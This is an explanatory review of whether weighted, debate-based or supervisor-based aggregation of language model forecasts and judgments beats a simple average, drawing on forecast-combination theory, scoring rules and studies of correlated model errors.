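# Whether sophisticated aggregation of language model judgments beats a simple average

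## What is being combined, and how the result is scored

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large collections of text, that answers questions in ordinary language. People use these models to make judgments, such as how likely an election result is, how good an essay is, or whether a solution is correct. Different models often disagree about the same question, and one model can give a different answer each time someone asks. Aggregation merges several answers into one. Its most basic form is the simple average, which counts every answer equally. More elaborate forms weight the answers, discard some of them, run a debate or a market among the models, or pass everything to another model that gives the final answer.

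Combining answers is already routine. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, 86% of the winners of a fall 2025 tournament for forecasting bots aggregated several forecasts. It is still unclear whether elaborate methods beat the simple average on new questions, and by how much. The answer depends on the kind of judgment, the averaging rule and the score.

### Probabilities, ratings and votes

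A probability is a number between 0 and 1 assigned to an event that will either happen or not. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) gave 15 models statements from a prediction market and told each model to end its reply with a probability. One statement was that the Doomsday Clock would stand at 60 seconds or less to midnight by the end of January 2026. A rating is a point on a scale, such as 7 out of 10 for an essay, which a researcher can compare with human experts' ratings. A vote picks one label from a short list, such as "correct" or "incorrect", or "answer A" or "answer B".

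The simple average applies directly to probabilities and ratings. For yes/no votes, it is the share of yes votes, and a majority vote rounds that share to 0 or 1. Rounding discards the size of the majority and removes a guarantee that the simple average has.

### Four averages of the same five forecasts

Suppose five models put the chance of some event at 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.97.

The five forecasts sum to 3.57, so their simple average is 0.714. The median is the middle forecast, 0.70, and would be the same whether the top forecast were 0.80 or 0.999. A trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest forecasts and averages the rest, which gives 0.683.

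The log-odds mean converts each probability p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), before averaging. Log-odds are zero at 50%, positive above it, and grow without limit as p approaches 1. The five forecasts become 0.20, 0.41, 0.85, 1.10 and 3.48. Their average is 1.21, which the formula 1/(1+e^−1.21) converts back to a probability of 0.770. The forecast of 0.97 contributes more than half of the log-odds total, which is why this rule gives the highest result.

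The log-odds mean's sensitivity to confident forecasts can be useful. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, considers a system that makes five runs per question and records 0.5 whenever a run crashes. If four runs give about 0.95 and one crashes, the simple average drops by about 9 percentage points and the log-odds mean by only about 4, because 0.5 is zero on the log-odds scale. The same sensitivity makes the combined forecast worse when the one confident model is wrong. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, still describe the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds as an open question.

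### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster says 0.8 for an event that happens and 0.3 for one that does not, the squared differences are 0.04 and 0.09, so the Brier score is 0.065. Lower scores are better. Always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster who scores above 0.25 does worse than someone with no information could.

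Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The same two forecasts have log losses of −ln 0.8 = 0.223 and −ln 0.7 = 0.357, which average 0.290. Constant 50% forecasts score 0.693. Some papers drop the minus sign and call the result a log score, so higher is better.

The Brier (quadratic) score and the log score are both proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters do best in expectation by reporting what they really believe. The two scores diverge near 0 and 1. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, describe the choice between them as a value judgment about whether 0.01 and 0.001 are quite different probabilities, as the log score treats them, or nearly the same, as the Brier score does. If an event happens, having forecast 0.001 instead of 0.01 raises the Brier penalty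 from 0.980 to 0.998 and the log loss from 4.61 to 6.91. A forecast of exactly 0 for an event that happens would make the log loss infinite, so Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, keep every merged forecast between 0.05 and 0.95.

The four averages of the five forecasts score as follows.

| Rule | Merged forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log loss, event happens | Log loss, it does not |
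|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.714 | 0.082 | 0.510 | 0.337 | 1.252 |
| Median | 0.700 | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.357 | 1.204 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.683 | 0.100 | 0.467 | 0.381 | 1.150 |
| Log-odds mean | 0.770 | 0.053 | 0.592 | 0.262 | 1.468 |

Which rule scores better depends on the outcome, so a single question can't show which is better in general. Over many questions like this one, the log-odds mean would earn a better Brier score than the simple average only if such events happened more than about 74% of the time, the midpoint between the two merged forecasts.

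On real questions, different aggregation rules can score almost the same. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) ran their forecasting agent ten times on each question in a set from ForecastBench, a public benchmark of questions about future events. The simple average scored 0.1140, the trimmed mean 0.1142 and the median 0.1138. A single run picked at random did worse, at 0.1182. Nearly all of the improvement came from combining the runs rather than from the choice among these three rules.

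### Why an average beats its average member

In 1994 Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, built their method on an exact relation between disagreement and error. Write m for the simple average of the forecasts, p for any one of them, and y for the outcome. Each forecast's error splits into two parts:

p − y = (p − m) + (m − y)

Square both sides and average over the forecasts. The cross term vanishes, because deviations from an average sum to zero, and the rest rearranges to:

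(m − y)² = mean of (p − y)² − mean of (p − m)²

The squared error of the simple average equals the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Since variance cannot be negative, the simple average's Brier score is never worse than the mean of its members' scores.

If the event happens, the five forecasts have squared errors of 0.2025, 0.1600, 0.0900, 0.0625 and 0.0009, with a mean of 0.1032. Their spread, the mean squared distance from their average of 0.714, is 0.0214. Subtracting the spread from the mean error gives 0.0818, which equals the average forecast's own squared error, (1 − 0.714)². If the event does not happen, the mean error rises to 0.5312 and the average forecast scores 0.5098, again 0.0214 better. The spread does not depend on the outcome, so anyone can compute this gain before the question resolves.

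The identity also holds for ratings and any other number scored by squared error. For log loss, the counterpart of the simple average is the log-odds mean. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that, under the log score, the log-odds mean gives the largest guaranteed improvement over picking a forecaster at random. They prove the same of the simple average under the Brier score. In the example, the log-odds mean lowers log loss by 0.095 relative to the members' average, whether or not the event happens. The simple average lowers it by 0.020 if the event happens and by 0.311 if it does not.

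Murphy shows that the simple average never scores worse than the average member under either score, while the standard proof does not extend to the log-odds mean under the Brier score. In the example, if the event does not happen, the log-odds mean scores 0.592, which is worse than the average member's 0.531.

This does not guarantee that the average beats its best member. When the event happens, the model that forecast 0.97 scores 0.0009 and the simple average scores 0.0818. That result is luck on a single question, but the better model can also beat the average over many questions. Suppose two models have Brier scores of 0.10 and 0.20. Their mean score is 0.15, so the averaged forecast beats the better model only if the spread exceeds 0.05. For two forecasts, the spread is a quarter of the squared gap between them, so the models would typically have to differ by more than 45 percentage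 points. If their scores were 0.16 and 0.18, a typical gap of more than 20 points would be enough. Averaging therefore works best among models of similar skill. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested 1,121 pairs of language model forecasters and found that the simple average matched or beat both members in 66% of them.

More spread does not always help, either. Krogh and Vedelsby note that a million identical networks carry no more information than one, and they recommend disagreement provided that individual errors do not rise. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) warns that these errors may often rise, since steps that make models more diverse can also make them worse. Adding a sixth model with a forecast of 0.05 to the five above increases the spread from 0.021 to 0.079 and, if the event happens, worsens the Brier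 score of the average from 0.082 to 0.157.

Majority voting lacks even the basic guarantee, since a group's vote can have a higher error than its average member, as *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) points out. Suppose three models judge three yes-or-no items, and each model gets two right and misses a different one. The vote is then right every time. If each model instead gets only one item right, and a different one, the vote is wrong every time, although the average member is right a third of the time. In both cases the models split two to one on every item, so disagreement alone cannot show whether voting helps or hurts.

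### The more elaborate methods

- Fitted weights count some models more than others, using questions with known answers to estimate how much more; equal weights often match or beat them all the same, a finding that forecasters call the combination puzzle.
- A learned aggregator, such as the small neural network that Douven trained, maps the whole list of forecasts to one probability and need not be an average at all.
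- Recalibration adjusts the merged probability afterwards, usually by extremizing it, which means pushing it away from 50%.
- Selection averages only some of the available models.
- A supervising model reads the individual answers, often with the reasoning behind them, and writes a final one.
- Debate lets models see each other's answers or reasons and revise their own; *Debate or Vote* (2025) treats a majority vote as a debate with zero rounds.
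- A market scoring rule quotes a running probability, lets each model move it in turn, and pays according to how much the move improved the eventual score.
- Wagering, which Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, propose for models that may hold private data and tools, uses stakes to set the weights.

### Three yardsticks

A report that one of these methods "improves accuracy" means little unless the reader knows the baseline. Studies use three baselines, sometimes within the same paper: the average member, the best member and the simple average of the members' judgments.

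Beating the average member, or one answer drawn at random, is a weak test of an aggregation method, because the simple average does so as a matter of arithmetic. Even combining repeated answers from a single model can be enough to pass. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) took five forecasts from the same model on each of 965 questions. Using the median of the five instead of a single forecast lowered the Brier score from 0.1655 to 0.1610 and the log loss from 0.5160 to 0.5029.

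The best member is usually harder to beat, and how much harder depends on the rest of the group. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language model judges gave little or no gain over its single best member, and sometimes did worse. Researchers often identify the best member from the test results themselves, as Peng and colleagues openly do, but a user has to choose a model before seeing those results.

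The simple average of the same answers is the right baseline for deciding whether a more sophisticated aggregation method is worth using. In the *AIA Forecaster* report, one of the supervising models read ten forecasts and reasoned its way to a final number, with a Brier score of 0.1168. This was better than the 0.1199 listed in the same table for no aggregation, but worse than the simple average's 0.1140, which appears in a separate table.

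For votes, *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) sets three increasingly strict baselines for a group of interacting models to beat: one model working alone, a majority vote among independent copies, and the rate at which at least one of those copies is right. The last is stricter than the accuracy of the best single copy, because a different copy can supply the right answer to each question. No method that only selects among the independent answers can exceed this rate, so a group that does must have produced right answers through interaction.

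### What a fair comparison needs

A sophisticated aggregation method and the simple average should be compared on the same inputs. Alur and colleagues built a supervisor that ran its own news searches to resolve disagreements between forecasts, and it scored 0.1125, better than the simple average. Part of that lead may come from the additional searches, which the averaged forecasts did not have, so the score alone cannot show how much came from better merging.

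A method with anything to tune must also be scored on held-out questions, which play no part in tuning or choosing it. Douven fitted weights on 160 questions that resolved before September 2025 and scored them on 94 that resolved later, after the training data of all 15 models ended. Peng and colleagues split shared questions at random into halves, one for fitting and one for scoring. This separation is weaker because some of their questions have linked parts, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities and whether it will rain in only the first. In the main experiment, linked parts can end up in different halves.

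The methods being compared must also use similar amounts of computation. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debates among three agents over three rounds beat a single agent by 3 to 7 percentage points on three question-answering tests, but had no advantage over a majority vote of nine independent answers from the same model. Debate did keep a lead in *MADIAVE* (2025), which gave each method ten calls to the model on the task of inferring product attributes and measured 87.9% accuracy for debate, 86.7% for a majority vote and 85.7% for a single answer. Even with equal calls, though, debate uses more computation because the models also reread a growing transcript. He and colleagues therefore count tokens, the word fragments in which models produce text, and compare each group with as many independent agents as would produce the same number of tokens. Their count still omits the computation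 used for rereading, because it includes only the tokens that models write.

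## Why equal weights are hard to beat: theory and the record of human and economic forecasts

Since the 1960s, economists have tried to improve on the simple average by giving better forecasters more weight, mostly in forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment. On later data, these weights have often done no better than equal ones. Much of the reason is arithmetic that applies just as well to language models. The same arithmetic shows when unequal weights should do better.

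### The record since 1969

In 1969 Bates and Granger worked out which weights minimize the expected squared error of two combined forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, credits their paper with starting the modern literature. The optimal weights depend on how large each forecaster's errors are and how closely the errors move together, both of which a user has to estimate from past forecasts. Bates and Granger also suggested a shortcut that ignores how the errors move together and weights each forecast by the inverse of its past mean squared error. Follow-up studies in 1974 and 1983 found that this shortcut worked better than the full formula.

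The simple average, an even cruder rule, also did well. In 1982 Makridakis and colleagues reported a forecasting competition on 1,001 time series in which the simple average of several methods beat the individual methods. A year later Makridakis and Winkler, in *Averages of Forecasts*, found that the average became more accurate as they added methods, and that the choice of methods mattered less. Clemen surveyed the literature in 1989 and listed the robustness of the simple average among the results still to be explained. Stock and Watson named this problem the forecast combination puzzle in a 2004 study of output growth in seven developed countries.

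Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013), in *Combining expert forecasts*, tested whether anything beats the simple average of forecasts from the European Central Bank's regular survey of professional forecasters. They tried trimmed means, weights based on past performance, least-squares estimates of the optimal weights and several other schemes. Only a few beat the simple average for GDP growth and unemployment, though the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation. But anyone who tries many schemes on one short record will find some winners by luck. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, note that the improvements became unclear once the test period included a financial crisis.

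The longer-running American survey allows more comparisons. Its members come and go, so Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, looked at groups of three forecasters who had predicted real GDP in at least 15 of the same quarters. He fitted weights for each group on the first two-thirds of those quarters and scored them on the rest. The simple average beat the fitted weights in 64% of 9,015 groups. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, required more than 40 shared quarters, and the simple average won in only about half of 6,648 groups. The groups overlap heavily, so they are far from independent tests, and the two studies cover different years. Still, the drop is consistent with fitted weights losing mainly because they have too little data.

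The M4 competition of 2018, which used a much larger dataset of 100,000 time series, gave similar results. A simple equal-weight combination ranked third on the yearly series, but the second most accurate entry overall used learned weights. It used one model, trained across many series, to choose weights for nine standard methods based on 42 statistical features of each series. Estimating the weights from so many series adds very little error to the forecast for each one.

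### The best weight for two forecasts

Let e1 and e2 be the errors of two forecasts, with variances v1 and v2 and covariance c. The covariance is positive when the two forecasts tend to miss in the same direction. Assume that both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero over many questions, and give them weights w and 1 − w. The combined error is w·e1 + (1 − w)·e2, and its variance is

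V(w) = w²·v1 + (1 − w)²·v2 + 2w(1 − w)·c

For probabilities, V is the expected Brier score. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the optimal weight on the first forecast:

w1 = (v2 − c) / (v1 + v2 − 2c)

The denominator, D, is the variance of e1 − e2, the difference between the two errors. V is quadratic in w, and D is the coefficient of w², so a weight that misses the optimum by d raises the error variance by exactly d²·D. A weight that is off by 0.1 therefore adds only one hundredth of D. D is small when two forecasters of similar skill tend to make the same mistakes.

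Equal weights differ from the optimal weights by (v2 − v1)/(2D), which raises the mean squared error by (v2 − v1)²/(4D). Because the skill gap is squared, optimal weights gain very little when the gap is small, but the gain grows quickly as the gap widens. The table shows two cases, both with an error correlation of 0.8.

| | Variances 1 and 1.1 | Variances 1 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance c | 0.839 | 0.980 |
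| Variance of the difference, D | 0.422 | 0.540 |
| Optimal weight on the better forecast | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Error variance with optimal weights | 0.939 | 0.999 |
| Error variance with equal weights | 0.945 | 1.115 |
| Excess error of equal weights | 0.6% | 11.6% |
| Past questions needed before fitting pays | about 160 | about 9 |

In the first case, the better forecaster alone has an error variance of 1. Averaging in the slightly worse one cuts this by 5.5%, and knowing the optimal weight exactly would cut it by only another 0.6%. In the second case, the simple average is worse than the better forecaster alone, and the optimal weight on the weaker one is close to zero.

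### The cost of estimating the weights

The last row of the table uses a result that Elliott and Liao give for weights that sum to one. With m forecasts and T past outcomes, estimating the weights raises the squared error by a share of about (m − 1)/T above what the optimal weights would achieve. Two forecasts need one estimated weight, so the cost is 1/T. It equals the 0.63% gain in the first case when T is 158, and the 11.6% gain in the second when T is 8.6. In general, two forecasts break even at

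T = 4(v1·v2 − c²) / (v2 − v1)²

This calculation assumes unbiased forecasts, independent questions, and error variances and a covariance that are the same for the fitting questions and the new ones. It is also a large-sample approximation, which is rough at nine questions. If the errors are normally distributed, the exact loss from fitting the weights is 1/(T − 2), which adds two questions to each break-even point. Elliott and Liao describe (m − 1)/T as the best case for fitted weights, so real break-even points will usually be higher.

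The error added by estimating weights grows with the number of forecasts. With 15 models and 160 resolved questions, as many as Douven used to fit weights, it would be 14/160, or almost 9%, of the total error. It also grows when the questions are hard to predict. Part of every forecaster's error is unavoidable. For example, an event with a true probability of 30% adds 0.21 to everyone's expected Brier score. Weights can't reduce this part, so it doesn't change the gain from optimal weights. But it makes past errors noisier evidence of who is better, and the error added by estimating weights is proportional to the total error.

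The standard explanation of the puzzle is error in estimating the weights. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) supported it with simulations and a reanalysis of one of Stock and Watson's studies. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) provided a general theory. The usual derivation treats the weights as fixed, but estimated weights vary from sample to sample. If they are independent of the new forecasts, the error variance rises by the variance of the estimated weight times D, which is the d²·D penalty averaged over the possible estimation errors. If the weights and forecasts are correlated, as they often are when both come from the same data, the combination can also be biased even though every member is unbiased. The "optimal" combination can then do worse than the simple average, or even than one of its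 members.

Qian and colleagues used the American survey to combine 13 or 14 forecasters' predictions of GDP prices, real GDP and unemployment from 1968 to 1990. Weights from an ordinary regression produced a mean squared error 64% to 117% higher than the simple average's, depending on the variable and on how the researchers filled in missing forecasts. The inverse-error weights that Bates and Granger suggested matched the simple average or beat it by up to 5%. These results are roughly what the estimation-error account predicts with only 89 quarters of data.

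Some results fit this account less well. *Forecast combination puzzle in the HAR model* studied a standard model of stock market volatility, which uses regression to weight the previous day's volatility and the averages of the past week and month. Replacing those weights with a simple average greatly improved forecasts for the Dow Jones index at every horizon. With daily data and only three weights, ordinary sampling error seems unlikely to explain a large difference. The theory is also disputed. Wang and colleagues cite Zischke and others (2022), who find, contrary to Claeskens and colleagues, that estimating the weights adds no bias or variability to the combination's performance in large samples. This dispute matters less with a few dozen resolved questions, because large-sample results are a poor guide to samples that small.

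The simple average's advantage can also be too small to matter in practice, as Smith and Wallis concluded about one of Stock and Watson's examples. Weighting schemes are often hard to tell apart with standard tests.

### How much there is to gain

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the possible gain from optimal weights is small. Elliott calculated the largest possible gain for forecasters with equal error variances, no negative correlations between their errors and no negative optimal weights. It is 11% of the error variance for three forecasters and 25% for four.

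A simple average is less accurate when some forecasters duplicate others, because it gives the duplicated opinion extra weight. Suppose forecasters A and B have uncorrelated errors with a variance of 1, and a third forecaster copies B. The simple average gives A's opinion one third of the weight and B's two thirds, for an error variance of 1/9 + 4/9 = 0.556. Weighting the two opinions equally would give 0.5, so the simple average's error variance is 11% higher. With a second copy of B it is 25% higher, and with nine identical forecasters against one it is 64% higher.

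But the penalty falls quickly once A and B also make similar mistakes, to 6% if their errors have a correlation of 0.3 and to 1.2% if it is 0.8. By the (m − 1)/T rule, fitted weights for these three forecasters would beat equal weights after 18 past outcomes if A and B are independent, but only after about 160 if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Few of the 1,229 pairs of American forecasters that Elliott examined had an error correlation below 0.4, and only one pair's was negative. The forecasters' error variances were also similar, perhaps because poor forecasters tend to leave the survey.

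These are worst cases for the simple average, and typical cases are much milder. Elliott and Liao drew correlation patterns at random under the same restrictions, and assumed that half of each forecaster's error variance came from unpredictable events that affected them all. In most draws, the simple average was less than 5% worse than the optimal weights. With seven forecasters, nearly all of the possible gains from optimal weights were smaller than the expected loss of accuracy from estimating those weights on 100 past outcomes. With 200 past outcomes, this was still true of 90% of the gains.

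However, assuming equal variances rules out the case where one forecaster is much better than the others, which is when unequal weights help most. A panel that mixes a leading language model with several weak ones would not meet this assumption.

### Changing conditions and preselected forecasters

Weights fitted to the past also fail when the forecasters' relative skill changes. Qian and colleagues simulated a series with two structural breaks (sudden changes in the process behind the data) and combined six forecasting models. When the weights were based on the whole history, every method they tried did 0.5% to 4.7% worse than the simple average.

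Using only recent data can exclude observations from before a break, but it leaves fewer observations for estimating each weight. When Qian and colleagues used only the latest 20 observations, regression weights became 64% worse than the simple average. Inverse-error weights became 2% better than the average, and a method called AFTER became 5% better. AFTER moves weight toward whichever forecasters have been most accurate, without trying to estimate the best possible combination. Breaks therefore favor equal weights over methods that need a long record, but not over every method. Language model panels face a similar problem whenever a company replaces a model, because the old version's record may be a poor guide to the new one.

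Part of the puzzle may come from how researchers choose the forecasters. Most studies start with candidates that have already been screened, so none is very bad and the best weights are close to equal. In another of Qian and colleagues' simulations, AFTER beat the simple average by 5.5% when they kept the best 80% of the candidate models, but by only 0.2% when they kept the best 10%. They also suspect publication bias, since researchers have more reason to remark on the simple average when it does surprisingly well. The record of professional forecasters is therefore weaker evidence about how the simple average would do in an unscreened pool.

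### Matching the best forecaster or improving on it

According to Qian and colleagues, many studies also use methods designed for the wrong goal. Sometimes no combination could do much better than the best single forecaster, and the aim should be to match that forecaster without knowing in advance who it is. In other cases the forecasters have different information, and a combination can beat them all.

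Suppose the outcome depends on a single signal plus noise. One forecaster sees the signal and the other always predicts the long-run average. No combination of the two beats the first forecaster alone, and the simple average does worse because it responds only half as strongly to the signal as it should. A method like AFTER soon gives nearly all the weight to the first forecaster.

Suppose the outcome is the sum of two independent signals and some noise, and each forecaster sees one signal. The simple average beats both forecasters, while AFTER does worse than the simple average because it is designed to match the better individual. But the simple average halves each signal, and the best combination adds the two forecasts together. The best weights are therefore equal but sum to 2, so a method that forces weights to sum to 1 cannot produce them.

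Krüger (2026) proves in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* that if each forecaster's stated uncertainty matches its actual accuracy on average, a weighted average of their probabilities is underconfident whenever they disagree. This holds for any fixed, nonnegative weights that sum to one, so changing the weights won't reliably correct the underconfidence. Correcting it takes a separate step, such as extremizing.

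Trying to match the best of K forecasters adds an unavoidable error that grows with the logarithm of K, so going from 4 forecasters to 16 doubles it. Trying to find the best combination adds more error, and with 1,000 past outcomes the same increase in forecasters roughly triples it.

A user who does not know which situation applies can use the data to choose. Qian and colleagues used AFTER to combine the forecasts produced by the simple average, by regression weights and by AFTER itself. On the American survey, plain AFTER beat the simple average by 5% to 10% for GDP prices but lost to it by 11% to 13% for real GDP. The two-level version kept the whole gain on prices and lost only 1% to 3% on real GDP. Qian and colleagues conclude that the puzzle largely disappears once a method includes the simple average among its options. Three variables from one survey that ends in 1990 are weak evidence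 for such a broad claim, but the design is sensible because being able to fall back on the simple average reduces the potential loss.

### Shrinking fitted weights toward equality

The standard compromise is to move fitted weights part of the way back toward equal ones. With m forecasters, each one's weight becomes

(1 − k) × fitted weight + k × 1/m

where k = 0 keeps the fitted weights and k = 1 gives the simple average. In Bayesian terms, the user starts from the belief that the forecasters are equally useful and changes it only as far as the evidence justifies. A more elaborate version, proposed by Diebold and Shin in 2019, first drops some forecasters and then shrinks the weights of the rest toward equality.

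In the two-forecast example, let g be the excess error from using equal weights and s the excess error from estimating the weights, both as shares of the error under optimal weights. If the estimated weight is right on average, the best shrinkage moves it a fraction k = s/(g + s) of the way toward equal weights. The excess error is then g·s/(g + s), which is smaller than both g and s, so this shrinkage beats both the simple average and the fitted weights. With variances of 1 and 1.1 and 50 past questions, g is 0.63% and s is 2%, so the best k is 0.76 and the excess error falls to 0.48%.

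That is a small improvement on 0.63%, and it assumes that the user knows g, which depends on the same hard-to-estimate variances and covariance. Elliott and Liao tested a practical version in simulations with eight forecasters and 100 past outcomes. When seven of the forecasters deserved equal weight and one deserved none, the mean squared error was 1.156 for the simple average, 1.230 for fitted weights and 1.155 for shrunken weights. Shrinkage removed the damage from fitting but barely improved on the simple average. When only two of the eight deserved any weight, the error was 1.735 for the simple average, 1.614 for fitted weights and 1.702 for shrunken weights, so shrinkage gave up most of the gain from fitting.

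Inverse-error weights are another cautious option, and Wang and colleagues recommend either these or the simple average when the historical record is short. These weights are nearly equal when forecasters have similar skill. With variances of 1 and 1.5, the better forecaster gets a weight of 0.60. The optimal weight in the earlier example was 0.96, because at a correlation of 0.8 the weaker forecaster adds almost no information, so inverse-error weights achieve only about 40% of the possible gain in that case.

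### When equal weights are right and when they are wrong

Elliott shows that, among weights that sum to one, equal weights are optimal if and only if every row of the error covariance matrix has the same sum. This matrix is a square table of the forecasters' error variances and covariances, with one row for each forecaster. A row's sum measures how closely that forecaster's errors move with the errors of the group average. If one forecaster's sum is lower than the others', giving that forecaster slightly more weight reduces the combined forecast's error.

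Two forecasters meet the condition when their error variances are equal. Larger groups meet it when all variances are equal and all correlations are equal, but they can also meet it with unequal correlations. Suppose two companies each supply two models, all four equally skilled, and each model's errors have a correlation of 0.9 with its sibling's and 0.5 with those of the other company's models. Every row of the error covariance matrix has the same sum, so equal weights are optimal.

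Krüger shows that equal weights are the best fixed weights under the Brier score if all forecasters have the same expected score and the average squared gap between two forecasters' probabilities is the same for every pair. The forecasts don't have to be unbiased. The second condition can easily be checked without knowing the outcomes. The result does not cover log loss.

Equal weights are clearly wrong when one forecaster or a small group is much better than the rest, as in the case with variances of 1 and 1.5. They are also wrong when the pool contains useless forecasts or many near-copies. When Qian and colleagues added a third forecast to two that each had useful information, the simple average got worse whether the third was worthless or an exact duplicate, while AFTER's performance barely changed.

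A user can sometimes correct for near-copies without fitting weights. Suppose one company supplies three of the four models and another supplies the fourth, with the same correlations as before. The optimal weight on the lone model is 46%. Equal weighting gives it only 25%, which makes the error variance 5.9% higher than the minimum. By the (m − 1)/T rule, fitting all four weights would beat equal weights only after about 50 resolved questions. But the user can instead average the three related models first, then average the result with the lone model. This comes within 0.2% of the optimum and requires no past questions, only knowledge of which models are related.

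## How often language models make the same mistakes

Averaging cancels errors only where they differ from model to model. If every model overestimates a probability, so does their average. How often models make the same mistakes therefore affects both how much averaging helps and whether unequal weights could help more. Researchers have measured this overlap on forecasts, numerical estimates and exam questions, and found it to be large in each case.

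### The effective number of models

Suppose N models are equally accurate, their errors are unbiased with variance v, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of r. The error variance of their simple average is

v × (r + (1 − r)/N)

If the models were independent, it would be v/N. Dividing v by the first expression gives the number of independent models that would do as well as the correlated group:

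effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) credits the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) develops the same idea for combined estimates.

As N grows, the term (1 − r)/N shrinks toward zero but r stays. The effective number therefore approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

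| Number of models | Effective number at r = 0.4 | Effective number at r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.17 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 2.46 | 1.42 |
| Limit, 1/r | 2.50 | 1.43 |

Averaging 100 models instead of 10 cuts the error variance by 12% if the correlation between their errors is 0.4, but by only 4% if it is 0.7. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

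The formula describes squared error, but some researchers also apply it to votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), for example, counts eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 as 2.6 independent votes. The formula is only a rough guide for votes, because their accuracy depends on more than the correlations between pairs of models.

### Forecasts and numerical estimates

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The models' errors (forecast minus outcome) had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.18 independent ones. The correlation hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

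Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because chance outcomes affect every forecaster alike. Even two perfect forecasters would have an error correlation of 1. But all three models also shared an avoidable error: they overestimated the probability of "yes" outcomes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Newer models also make very similar forecasts. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from seven companies' models for all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup before kickoff. The models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. The simple average of their forecasts improved on the average model's Brier score by only 0.0047, on a scale from 0 to 2. Web search improved the score by 0.023, about five times as much. The models may have agreed partly because the best of them roughly matched the bookmakers' odds, which left little to disagree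 about.

Fortuna and Bertalanič avoided unpredictable outcomes by using Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that already have a definite value. Fifteen open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, gave 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. The errors, measured in powers of ten, had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Thirty answers from one model were therefore worth 1.10 independent answers, and thirty from different models would be worth 1.65.

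Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its typical error by a median of 1.7%. If the errors on each question had been as likely to be too high as too low, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. The answers to any one question varied independently around the wrong value. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, although this pattern explained only about 17% of the question-specific error. The models were fairly small and had their reasoning modes turned off, so the exact figures may differ for the strongest models.

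### The same wrong answers on exams

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, mostly through stored answers to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. This excludes agreement that comes from both models being right.

On the Helm leaderboard, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

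Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm after adjusting for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers. On Helm, the rate was about 13 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average than for an average pair. Choosing models from different companies therefore removes only part of the overlap, and choosing the most accurate models tends to increase it. Spiro suggests overlapping training data as one cause, and *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) points to training on people's preferences between answers.

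*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, above the average model's 0.746 but below the best model's 0.905.

Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's shortfall to correlated errors, but uneven skill probably contributed too. Individual accuracy ranged from 0.577 to 0.905. Four models beat the vote, and the other eleven could outvote them. The comparison covers only an unweighted vote of the whole panel, so it does not show that every combination would lose to the best model.

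At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group collectively "knows" the answers. This is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed independently at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

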